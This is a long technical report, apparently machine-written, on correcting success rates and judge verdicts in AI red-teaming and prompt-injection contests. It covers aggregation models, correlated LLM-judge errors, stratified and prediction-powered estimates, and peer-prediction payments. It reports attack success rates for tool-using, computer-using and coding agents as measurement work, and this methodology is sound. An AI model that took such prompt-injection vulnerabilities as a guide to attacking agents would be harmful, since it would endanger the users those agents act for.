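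In simulations of a majority vote, the weights reduced accuracy when active workers were at least as accurate as others. An organiser usually can't tell whether active workers are less accurate without knowing the true labels. Weighting also can't recover a verdict that a claimant would never give, because the weight would require dividing by a probability of zero. An organiser can avoid much of the problem by assigning attempts to graders at random.

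### When graders make the same mistake

Shared mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the organiser adds two graders to the original three, and both have learned the lenient grader's loose reading of the rule and always give the same verdict as that grader. They add no information, but a model that treats them as independent raises the disputed attempt's probability of success from 16% to 47%. Adding a third such grader raises it to 65%.

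This happens even though the model has the correct error table for every grader. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case in which assuming independence almost certainly gives the wrong label, even with the correct error rate for each judge. Its remedy is to add terms for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree beyond what the true label explains, so that redundant votes can count for less.

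The problem is worse when the model also has to estimate the error tables. It may fit the lenient group's perfect agreement by treating their verdict as the truth. In the example, it would then estimate the success rate at 60%, twice the true rate, and the careful grader's sensitivity at only 48%, even though that grader is the most accurate.

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them can be much less informative than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another to nine models from seven model families. The reference answer for each was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth:

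effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models as judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse, at 70.7%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

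Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority answers. But shared mistakes remained common on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. On those questions, the panel was worth 2.67 votes.

A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found that a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts had about 2.6 effective votes but still beat every individual judge. Kohli, however, found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel. Whether a panel beats its best judge may depend on the task and on how good that judge is.

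Using different models generally helps more than asking one model repeatedly. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of copies of a single Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. But even different families aren't fully independent. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

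### When graders have seen too few attempts

In all five of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, most workers answered only a few questions. If a grader has seen ten attempts and only one was a real success, the grader's estimated sensitivity will be close to either 0% or 100%. The model may then give far too much weight to that grader's next verdict.

One remedy is to start with a cautious guess about each grader and let the data change it gradually. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) does this when it combines labels from two language models. Its settings roughly amount to adding two imaginary correct verdicts and half an imaginary wrong one for each true label. If the data contained only one success, a grader who recognised it would then have an estimated sensitivity of 86% instead of 100%, and a grader who missed it would have 57%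 instead of 0%.

A newer method may also need less data. *AGORA* (2026) weights language-model judges by their estimated reliability and uses evidence from one scoring criterion to improve the estimates for others. It reports that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. But it also learns only from the judges, so it inherits any bias they all share.

### How gold items anchor the model

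Gold items give the model some labels that don't depend on the graders' opinions. The organiser keeps μᵢ at 1 for known successes and at 0 for known failures in every round. If several graders accept known failures, that is evidence that their agreement reflects leniency.

Gold items also establish which of the model's labels means "success" and which means "failure". Without them, the model fits the verdicts equally well if the two labels are swapped throughout, along with the error tables. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the version in which most graders are right, but this fails if most of them make the same mistake.

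A few gold items may have too little influence if the organiser adds them to thousands of other attempts. With 50 gold items among 1,000 attempts, the labels for 95% of the items used to estimate each error table would still depend on the graders' own opinions. The organiser can instead estimate sensitivity and specificity from the gold items alone and keep those estimates fixed, but this needs a reasonable number of both known successes and known failures. With 50 known failures, the estimated specificity of the lenient grader would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

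Zheng and colleagues found that gold items often brought only small gains. In the sentiment task, where each item had 20 answers, using the results of a 20-question entry test lowered Dawid–Skene's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. In the product task, with three answers per item, a simulated test raised it by 0.3 points. Gold items should help more when graders share a loose reading of the rule, because more verdicts from the same graders can't correct that reading.

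*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses a small labelled set to find the language-model judges that most often endorse labels known to be wrong. It then treats these judges as a cluster whose agreement deserves less trust.

However, graders' mistakes can be related even if each grader's error table is correct. With enough gold items, the organiser can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often attempts with each combination of verdicts are real successes. If experts check 50 attempts that the claimant and the lenient grader accepted but the careful grader rejected, and find eight successes, the estimated success rate for that combination is 16%, whether or not the graders' mistakes are related. Three graders have eight possible combinations, and each extra grader doubles that number, so this is practical only for a small panel.

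### Mixing human and model graders

Language models can cheaply provide most of the verdicts, and people can concentrate on the cases that need them. One simple approach is to send an attempt to people whenever the models disagree. In Kohli's main test, the models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions, which included about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 or so were among the 319 unanimous verdicts, so people should also check a random sample of those.

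Adding more model verdicts may not replace many human checks. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design software, compared nine language-model judgements with those of two human reviewers. A single model judgement agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. Taking the majority verdict of all nine raised agreement with each reviewer by only about one percentage point.

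Models may also share a bias towards accepting what they grade. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that language-model judges were good at recognising correct answers but poor at rejecting wrong ones, and that a majority vote didn't solve this. The paper tested a "minority veto", under which a small number of negative verdicts can overrule the majority. In the three-grader example, letting any one grader veto a claim gives the same decisions as the full probability calculation. The paper also used a small set of human-checked answers to estimate and correct the judges' bias directly.

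*HyPAC* (2026) divides the work between a fast model, a slower model that reasons before it answers, and human annotators, with a guarantee on the overall error rate. It usually treats the human label as the truth, so a contest organiser can rely on this guarantee only if the annotators apply the success rule correctly.

### When disagreement isn't error

All of these methods assume that a hidden true label exists. That assumption is reasonable when graders are judging whether an agent transferred money, but less reasonable when they are judging whether a joke relies on a harmful stereotype. The moderate agreement among reviewers in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study could reflect mistakes, real differences of opinion, or both.

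Two panels can each be reliable and still disagree. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined the ratings that three experts and five crowdworkers gave to 1,600 summaries. One language-model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. Random noise can't explain the gap, because the crowd's combined ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did, so the two groups were apparently judging different things. An organiser who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore has to specify the group of people it was compared with.

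Combining verdicts into one label can hide an important disagreement between groups. Suppose 100 people assess a reply, 20 of whom belong to the group it describes. Of those 20, 18 call it harmful, as do eight of the other 80. Only 26% call it harmful overall, so a majority vote labels it harmless. Dawid–Skene would probably give the same label and treat the 18 verdicts as mistakes. Another reply might also receive 26%, but with objections spread evenly across both groups. Separate figures for each group are needed to show that the first reply particularly offends the people it describes.

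Something like this may have happened in Adversarial Nibbler. The raters were probably a less diverse group than the participants, and their majority votes confirmed almost none of the stereotypes that participants had reported.

Some evidence also supports using a single label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes six German-speaking annotators who labelled hate speech on TikTok. An independent expert who couldn't see their labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of 120 sampled items, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual annotators more than they agreed with one another, which suggests that the vote removed some random error. But a single expert may share the majority's point of view, so this agreement doesn't show that the minority was always wrong.

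An organiser can often tell error from disagreement by asking graders for their reasons. A grader who missed a line in the log will usually change the verdict after seeing it. Two graders who still disagree after reading the same words may be applying different standards, and a clearer success rule might resolve the disagreement. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreements between language models to choose which cases experts should study when revising labelling instructions. A few hours of expert work produced better instructions than an earlier process that took months. Organisers could do the same with practice attempts before a contest opens.

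If the disagreement remains, the organiser should keep every verdict and report the spread, broken down by any group whose views are relevant. Prizes still need a yes-or-no decision, so the rules should state in advance how many graders, and from which groups, must call a reply harmful. Small panels give a poor estimate of the spread. If 26% of people would object to a reply, a random panel of five has a 22% chance of including none of them and an 11% chance of having a majority who object. Larger panels cost more, but the organiser can reserve them for the behaviours on which people still disagree after discussing the rule.

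## Correcting the success rate and publishing it

Once experts have reached final verdicts on the audited attempts, the organiser can estimate how many of all the attempts succeeded. In the contest from the start of the report, participants made 10,000 attempts and claimed 1,500 successes, or 15%. Suppose experts grade random samples of 300 claimed successes and 500 other attempts. They uphold 180 of the claims and find 10 successes among the other attempts.

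- Claims: 180 / 300 = 60%, and 60% of 1,500 is 900 successes.
- Non-claims: 10 / 500 = 2%, and 2% of 8,500 is 170 successes.

The estimated total is 1,070 successes, a rate of 10.7%, so the claimed rate is inflated by 4.3 percentage points.

An organiser who audited only the claims would get 900 successes, or 9.0%, which is too low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates similarly, by multiplying them by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. This removes false successes but can't add the real successes the judge missed.

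### How precise the estimate is

Let *W*₁ be the share of attempts that participants claimed, *p*₁ the share of audited claims that experts upheld, and *n*₁ the number of claims audited. *W*₀, *p*₀ and *n*₀ are the same quantities for non-claims. The calculation above is then:

estimated rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₀*p*₀

Statisticians call this a stratified estimator, because it estimates each group (or stratum) separately and weights it by its size. A share *p* measured on *n* random attempts has a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Multiplying the share by *W* multiplies its variance by *W*², and the variances add because the organiser drew the two samples separately:

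variance = *W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₀²*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀

Here the variance is 0.0000180 + 0.0000283 = 0.0000463. The standard error is its square root, 0.68 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors are 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9.4% to 12.0%, well below the claimed 15%.

The organiser can also multiply each term by the share of the group that experts did not grade, which is 80% for claims and 94% for non-claims. This barely changes the interval here. If experts grade every attempt in a group, such as the claims that decide prizes, that share is zero and the group adds no sampling error. An audit with more groups needs another term for each additional group.

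Non-claims account for 61% of the variance, even though only 2% of them succeeded. Each success found among them represents 17 attempts, so an eleventh would raise the estimate by 0.17 points, more than three extra upheld claims would, since those represent five attempts each. With 800 grades in total, grading about 305 claims and 495 non-claims would give the most precise estimate, which is almost exactly the split used here.

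The variance formula fails if experts find no successes among the non-claims, because it treats their success rate as exactly zero. With no successes in *n* random attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For example, if experts had graded 500 of the unsubmitted attempts in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and found no successes, they could have missed up to about 1,220 across all the unsubmitted attempts, enough to raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 3.6%.

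### Correcting the rate from known errors

Another correction starts from how often participants make each kind of mistake. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also produce false positives and false negatives. It rearranges the earlier formula for a judge's measured rate, with participants' claims as the verdicts:

claimed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

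Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives:

claimed rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction follows:

true rate = (claimed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The audit supplies the two error rates once its results are scaled up to the whole contest:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
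|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Not claimed | 170 | 8,330 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 900 / 1,070, or 0.841, and specificity is 8,330 / 8,930, or 0.933. The corrected rate is (0.150 + 0.933 − 1) / (0.841 + 0.933 − 1), which is 10.7% again. The two methods must agree because they use the same table.

The formula is more tempting when the error rates come from another source. Suppose the organiser had measured them in an unpaid practice round, where participants were more cautious, and found a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected rate would be 0.13 / 0.78, or 16.7%. The organiser would conclude that participants had under-reported their successes, although they had over-reported them.

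Nearly all of this error comes from specificity. Changing only the sensitivity to 0.80 would give a corrected success rate of 11.3%, while changing only the specificity to 0.98 would give 15.8%. Specificity has the larger effect because most attempts are failures, and paid participants reported 6.7% of their failures as successes, compared with 2% for unpaid participants. An organiser therefore has to measure error rates under the same prizes, penalties and submission rules as the contest itself.

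*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that in medical studies the error rates must carry over to the people in the main study. It also notes that badly mismatched error rates can produce an impossible result. With a claimed rate of 15%, any specificity below 85% gives a negative success rate, as long as the claims are better than chance. A negative rate would alert the organiser to the mistake, but nothing would reveal it when the result is a plausible 16.7%.

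Their example also shows how imprecise the correction can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. A validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and correcting for these reduced the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Uncertainty about specificity, which was measured on only 32 people without HIV, accounts for about four-fifths of the variance.

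Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. In simulations with 200 human-graded items, this later interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

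### Prediction-powered inference

Recent work on language-model judges mostly uses a different method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. PPI starts with cheap verdicts on every attempt, then subtracts their average error, which experts measure on a random sample:

PPI estimate = rate from cheap verdicts − average of (cheap verdict − expert verdict)

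A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The verdicts being corrected usually come from a language model, but participants' claims can be used instead. If experts grade 800 attempts drawn at random from all 10,000, a sample with the same error rates as the full set would contain 48 false claims and about 14 missed successes. The claims would therefore overstate the success rate by about 4.3 percentage points. Subtracting that from the claimed rate of 15% gives a corrected rate of 10.7%.

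A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the cheap verdicts receive:

PPI++ estimate = expert rate in the sample + λ × (cheap rate overall − cheap rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain too many claims, its success rate is probably too high, and the second term brings the estimate down. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the claims. The best value in the example is 0.58, the difference between the 60% success rate of claims and the 2% rate of non-claims.

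Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples. It is also equivalent to the stratified estimator, which groups the graded attempts by their cheap verdict, finds the success rate in each group and weights the groups by size. The only difference in the running example is that the organiser deliberately graded a larger share of the claims.

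The table compares the methods on the running example, with 800 expert grades for each method. Its figures treat the 10,000 attempts as fixed and do not include the small gain in precision from having graded 8% of them.

| Method | How experts' attempts are drawn | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | At random from all attempts | ±2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates counted directly in the sample | At random from all attempts | ±2.4 |
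| PPI | At random from all attempts | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | At random from all attempts | ±1.6 |
| Stratified estimator | 300 claims and 500 non-claims | ±1.3 |

The organiser would have to grade about 2,060 attempts to match the stratified audit using expert grades alone. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the claims, because this version doesn't adjust for the sample containing too many or too few claims by chance, and dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 magnifies the errors.

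Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen with a language-model judge beats expert grades alone. The judge has to be more accurate when successes are rare. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition requires both to be at least 92.5% when the true success rate is 10.7%, and at least 97.3% when it is 3%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

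Ordinary PPI can also be less precise than expert grades alone. If a judge were right about 80% of successes and 80% of failures, PPI's margin in the example would be ±2.9 points, compared with ±2.1 for the experts alone, because the judge adds more noise than information. PPI++ would reduce λ to about 0.29 and give ±1.9. Chen and colleagues found similar differences on real votes comparing pairs of chatbots, using people's votes as the truth for 10% of the comparisons. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, PPI 35 to 44, and Rogan–Gladen 76 to 96, which is almost useless for a rate between 0% and 100%.

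### How good the judge and the sample have to be

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for deciding in advance whether a judge will help:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of human grades, *N* is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the running example ρ² is 0.45, so 800 human grades combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 1,360 human grades alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and found that a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 is not worth using.

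The judge's developers have to tune it on data separate from the audited attempts. If they adjust its instructions after looking at those attempts, it will be more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The attempts that experts grade also have to be a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered inference methods for evaluating AI assume a fixed sampling plan. An organiser who keeps grading whichever model looks worst so far needs one of the newer adaptive methods.

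Arawjo's minimum of 30 human grades per condition is too low for most red-teaming contests. At a 3% success rate, 30 random attempts would contain about one success.

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees well with humans. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters on yes-or-no verdicts, yet comparisons between equally good systems showed a significant difference about 37% of the time instead of the expected 5%. A judge that favours one side can distort a comparison, and an overall agreement score may not reveal that bias.

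### Reusing error rates for another model or contest

Auditing every model separately is expensive, so organisers may want to measure error rates once and reuse them. Whether this works depends on what has changed since the rates were measured.

Suppose a developer strengthens the model halfway through the contest, and the true success rate falls from 10.7% to 5%. If participants' sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the claimed rate falls to 10.6%. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates correctly gives 5%. The stratified estimator gives 8.1%, because it still uses the old audit's success rates of 60% for claims and 2% for non-claims. Lee and colleagues showed that PPI has the same weakness when the human-graded items come from a period or population with a different success rate.

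If the success rate stays the same but a prize makes people less careful, sensitivity and specificity change, and the Rogan–Gladen correction fails, as it did with the unpaid round. Without a new audit, a contest organiser often can't tell whether the success rate or the accuracy of the reports has changed.

The judge's error rates can also differ between models in the same contest. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but using one set of error rates for both made it look 33 points worse (95% interval 19 to 49 points worse). PPI++ with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval also missed the true value.

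The warning sign was Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each model, with an interval for the difference. But on maths questions that interval included zero, and using the same error rates for both models still produced a false difference of 9 points that looked reliable. An organiser who wants to rank models should therefore audit each one, or make a weaker claim.

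### When a few people make most of the attempts

The interval from 9.4% to 12.0% describes the 10,000 attempts in this contest. It is valid even if one person made half of them, because the organiser chose the audited attempts at random. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as what rate another group of similar participants would have achieved, and estimating that requires treating the participants as the sample.

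As with the claims in a randomised trial, correlation within a person's attempts increases the variance. When people make different numbers of attempts, the multiplier is roughly:

1 + (Σ*m*² / Σ*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of attempts each person made, and ρ is now the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. Suppose ρ is 0.05. If 100 people make 100 attempts each, the multiplier is about 6. If five of them make 1,000 each and the other 95 share the remaining 5,000, it is about 27. Adding the audit's error gives a margin of about 2 percentage points in the even contest and 3.4 in the uneven one. The interval for the uneven contest is 7.3% to 14.1%.

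Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of models, a correlation of 0.0002 within subjects meant that telling the models apart required 19% more questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), allowing for related questions made the standard errors of real evaluations up to three times as large.

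The organiser doesn't have to estimate ρ. A cluster bootstrap, which *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021) describes as one of the most robust methods for related records, resamples people instead of attempts:

1. List the participants, with all of each person's attempts, claims and expert verdicts.
2. Draw the same number of participants at random with replacement. Someone drawn twice counts twice, with everything they did, and someone not drawn is left out.
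3. Recount the claims and non-claims, recalculate the share of successes in each audited group, and work out the corrected rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can resample whole clusters automatically. But *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) explains that the method becomes unreliable when there are few participants or when their numbers of attempts are very uneven. If one person made half the attempts, about 37% of the resamples will leave that person out, and the distribution of resampled success rates may have two peaks. The organiser should then also publish the success rate without that person's attempts.

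Contest data can be very uneven. Dziemian and colleagues wrote that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. They also found five families of nearly identical successful attacks that worked across models and scenarios. Four of the families, including the largest, with 63 attacks, each came from a single person.

The published intervals make little allowance for dependence between attempts. They give success rates of 4.82% for agents using software tools (4.68% to 4.96%), 3.13% for agents operating a computer (2.96% to 3.31%) and 2.51% for coding agents (2.41% to 2.62%). Intervals that treat every attempt as independent would be this narrow with about 210,000 attempts, and the contest had 271,588. If the standard errors were three times as large, tool use would still stand out as the most vulnerable setting, but the intervals for computer use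 and coding would overlap.

### What no correction can repair

An audit can establish how often attempts in a contest succeeded, but not how often real attacks succeed, because contestants' attempts aren't a random sample of real attacks. Contestants choose targets for points, practise on them and stop when the prizes run out. A criminal may have a different goal, more time or less skill.

Real attackers also usually know less than the participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, who saw the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound doesn't apply to attackers who can respond to the agent, because participants had only one turn. Even a low rate can mean many successful attacks if an agent reads thousands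 of outside documents a day.

An organiser could reweight the results to match the mix of real attacks, but nobody has a reliable count of those attacks. If half of them targeted coding agents and half targeted agents using tools, the contest's success rates would average 3.7%. Even with a reliable count, reweighting by setting wouldn't adjust for attackers' skill or persistence.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the attacks of interest before collecting any results, by specifying attackers' goals, the resources and information available to them, and what counts as success. The success rate then estimates something specific. They also point out that red teaming often doesn't need a rate, because one verified break shows that a weakness exists, however many attempts failed.

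Every correction also assumes the experts' judgments are right. If the experts in the running example mistook 1% of failures for successes, about half of the successes they found among the non-claims would be errors, and the corrected rate would fall from 10.7% to about 9.8%. The interval doesn't account for possible expert errors, a badly written success rule, or failed attempts that participants made on another website before the log began.

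### What to publish

A contest report needs enough detail for readers to recalculate the rate and see what it covers. Here is the running example in that form, with invented rules and the uneven group of participants:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success rule | The agent transfers money to an account its user has not approved, and the log shows the completed transfer |
| What counts as an attempt | One conversation with the agent, including abandoned ones |
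| Model | Exact version and settings, and any changes during the contest |
| Participants | 100, of whom five made half the attempts |
| Attempts and claims | 10,000 attempts, 1,500 claims |
| Prize rules | $50 for each verified success, and no penalty for a rejected claim |
| First judge | Participants' own claims |
| Audit | 300 claims and 500 non-claims, drawn at random and graded by experts who did not know which were claims |
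| Audit results | 180 and 10 successes |
| Sensitivity and specificity of claims | 84.1% and 93.3% |
| Claimed success rate | 15.0% |
| Corrected success rate | 10.7%, from the stratified estimator |
| 95% interval for these attempts | 9.4% to 12.0% |
| 95% interval for similar participants | 7.3% to 14.1% |

If a language model judges the claims, the report should also give the model's version and instructions. Arawjo recommends this, as well as describing how the organiser recruited the human graders and combined their verdicts. Fiedler also recommends stating which kinds of random variation each interval covers, which is why the table has two intervals.

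Contest papers already publish much of this. Dziemian and colleagues give the success criteria, the prize pool and the numbers of participants, attempts, submissions and successes, but their success rates use the judges' verdicts without correction. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives the numbers of attempts, participants and successes for the 2025 contest, and its rates also rely on the original verdicts. That contest had $171,800 in prizes, and two non-specialist verdicts on each of 300 randomly chosen successes would have cost about $1,100 at Souly and colleagues' price. As early as 2019, Nie and colleagues published both claimed and verified error rates for every round.

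System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests, vary more. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had published attack success rates for four kinds of agent. OpenAI's card for the older GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but didn't give separate rates for each kind of agent or show how the rates changed with repeated attempts. The original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers, but readers can't calculate a success rate from these measures of effort.

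In the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the lowest result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Such a result isn't comparable to a contest's success rate. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their benchmark of successful attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the contest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.5% and 0.5%. Developers who give a benchmark result in a card therefore also need to explain how the benchmark's creators chose the attacks.

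## Paying for honest reports when few can be checked

Besides correcting reports afterwards, an organiser can try to get more honest ones by paying people for accurate verdicts, but experts can check only a small share of those verdicts. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules designed for this problem, pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so the organiser doesn't need to know the right answer.

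In the examples below, graders decide whether attempts succeeded. Each grader recognises 90% of successes and 90% of failures, and the graders' mistakes are independent.

### Why simple agreement doesn't work

The simplest rule pays two graders whenever they agree. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched.

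If 20% of attempts succeed, two honest graders agree 82% of the time. If both call everything a success, they agree every time and don't have to read anything. A rule that pays graders for agreeing therefore pays them more for useless verdicts than for honest ones.

Paying graders for agreement can also lead an otherwise honest grader to misreport a rare verdict. If only 5% of attempts succeed, most attempts that a grader judges successful are actually failures. A grader who sees a success should expect the other grader to agree only 36% of the time, so reporting "failure" is more likely to earn the payment. With these graders, "failure" is the better choice whenever the true success rate is below 10%. The success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was about 3%.

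Specialist knowledge causes a similar problem. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but expects others to see only a lynx. The player earns more by writing "lynx".

### Scoring predictions

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents a way to reward rare but honest verdicts. The organiser converts each verdict into a prediction of what another grader will say, then scores the prediction. The score can be the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the other grader's actual verdict.

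With 5% successes, a verdict of "success" becomes a prediction that the other grader has a 36% chance of also saying "success". A verdict of "failure" becomes a prediction of 10%. For a grader who has seen a success, the scores are:

| Verdict | If the other says "success" (36% chance) | If the other says "failure" (64% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −1.03 | −0.44 | −0.65 |
| Failure | −2.26 | −0.11 | −0.88 |

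The honest verdict now scores better, even though the other grader will probably disagree with it. The organiser can add a constant to make every payment positive, or scale up the scores to make careful reading worthwhile.

This method requires the organiser to know the success rate and the graders' accuracy, which are often what the contest is meant to measure. Honesty is also only one of the scheme's equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing alone. If all graders always say "failure", each scores −0.11, which is better than the average of −0.38 when all are honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes penalties when everyone gives the same answer.

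*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a method that doesn't require the organiser to know these rates. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are "more common than collectively predicted". If graders predict that 20% of them will call a reply harmful and 35% do, "harmful" scores ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, while "harmless" scores ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

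Bayesian truth serum works because people tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is. Someone with a minority opinion can therefore expect it to be more common than the group predicts. This makes the method attractive for judging stereotypes, where the majority may be wrong. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

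But Prelec's guarantee holds only with a very large number of respondents, and a contest usually has two or three graders per attempt. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that a later version of his method works with small groups but pays the maximum when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

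Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a simpler solution that uses each grader's verdicts on several attempts. In its most basic form, it works as follows:

1. Give two graders several attempts each, with at least one in common. Don't tell them which ones they share.
2. Add 1 point if they agree on a shared attempt.
3. Pick one other attempt from each grader, making sure the two are different. Subtract 1 point if the verdicts on these unrelated attempts match.

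The average payment is therefore the rate of agreement on shared attempts minus the rate of agreement on unrelated ones.

If 20% of attempts succeed, each honest grader reports "success" 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, of the time. Two honest graders agree on a shared attempt when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Their verdicts on unrelated attempts match with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or 0.615. An honest grader therefore scores 0.82 − 0.615, or 0.205 points, on average.

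| First grader | Second grader | Agreement on shared attempts | Agreement on unrelated attempts | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 82.0% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
| Always says "success" | Honest | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0 |
| Always says "success" | Always says "success" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Changes 30% of "failure" judgements to "success" | Honest | 65.2% | 50.9% | 0.143 |
| Changes 30% of "failure" judgements to "success" | Does the same, independently | 60.1% | 50.1% | 0.100 |

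A grader who always gives the same verdict agrees with others as often on unrelated attempts as on shared ones, so their average payment is zero. A grader who inflates only some verdicts still earns something, but less than an honest grader.

If *a* is both graders' accuracy and *s* is the true success rate, honest graders earn an average of:

2(2*a* − 1)²*s*(1 − *s*)

The paper's final formula omits the first 2, although an earlier line of the derivation gives the right result. When only 1% of attempts succeed, honest reporting earns only 0.013 points, so the organiser has to pay much more per point when the target model is well defended.

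Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is for yes-or-no verdicts. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, a grader who sees a 4 can expect others to say 3 or 4, so graders could earn more by reporting 3s and 4s as the same number. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from online courses to test how often this problem might arise. The condition that makes the original method safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

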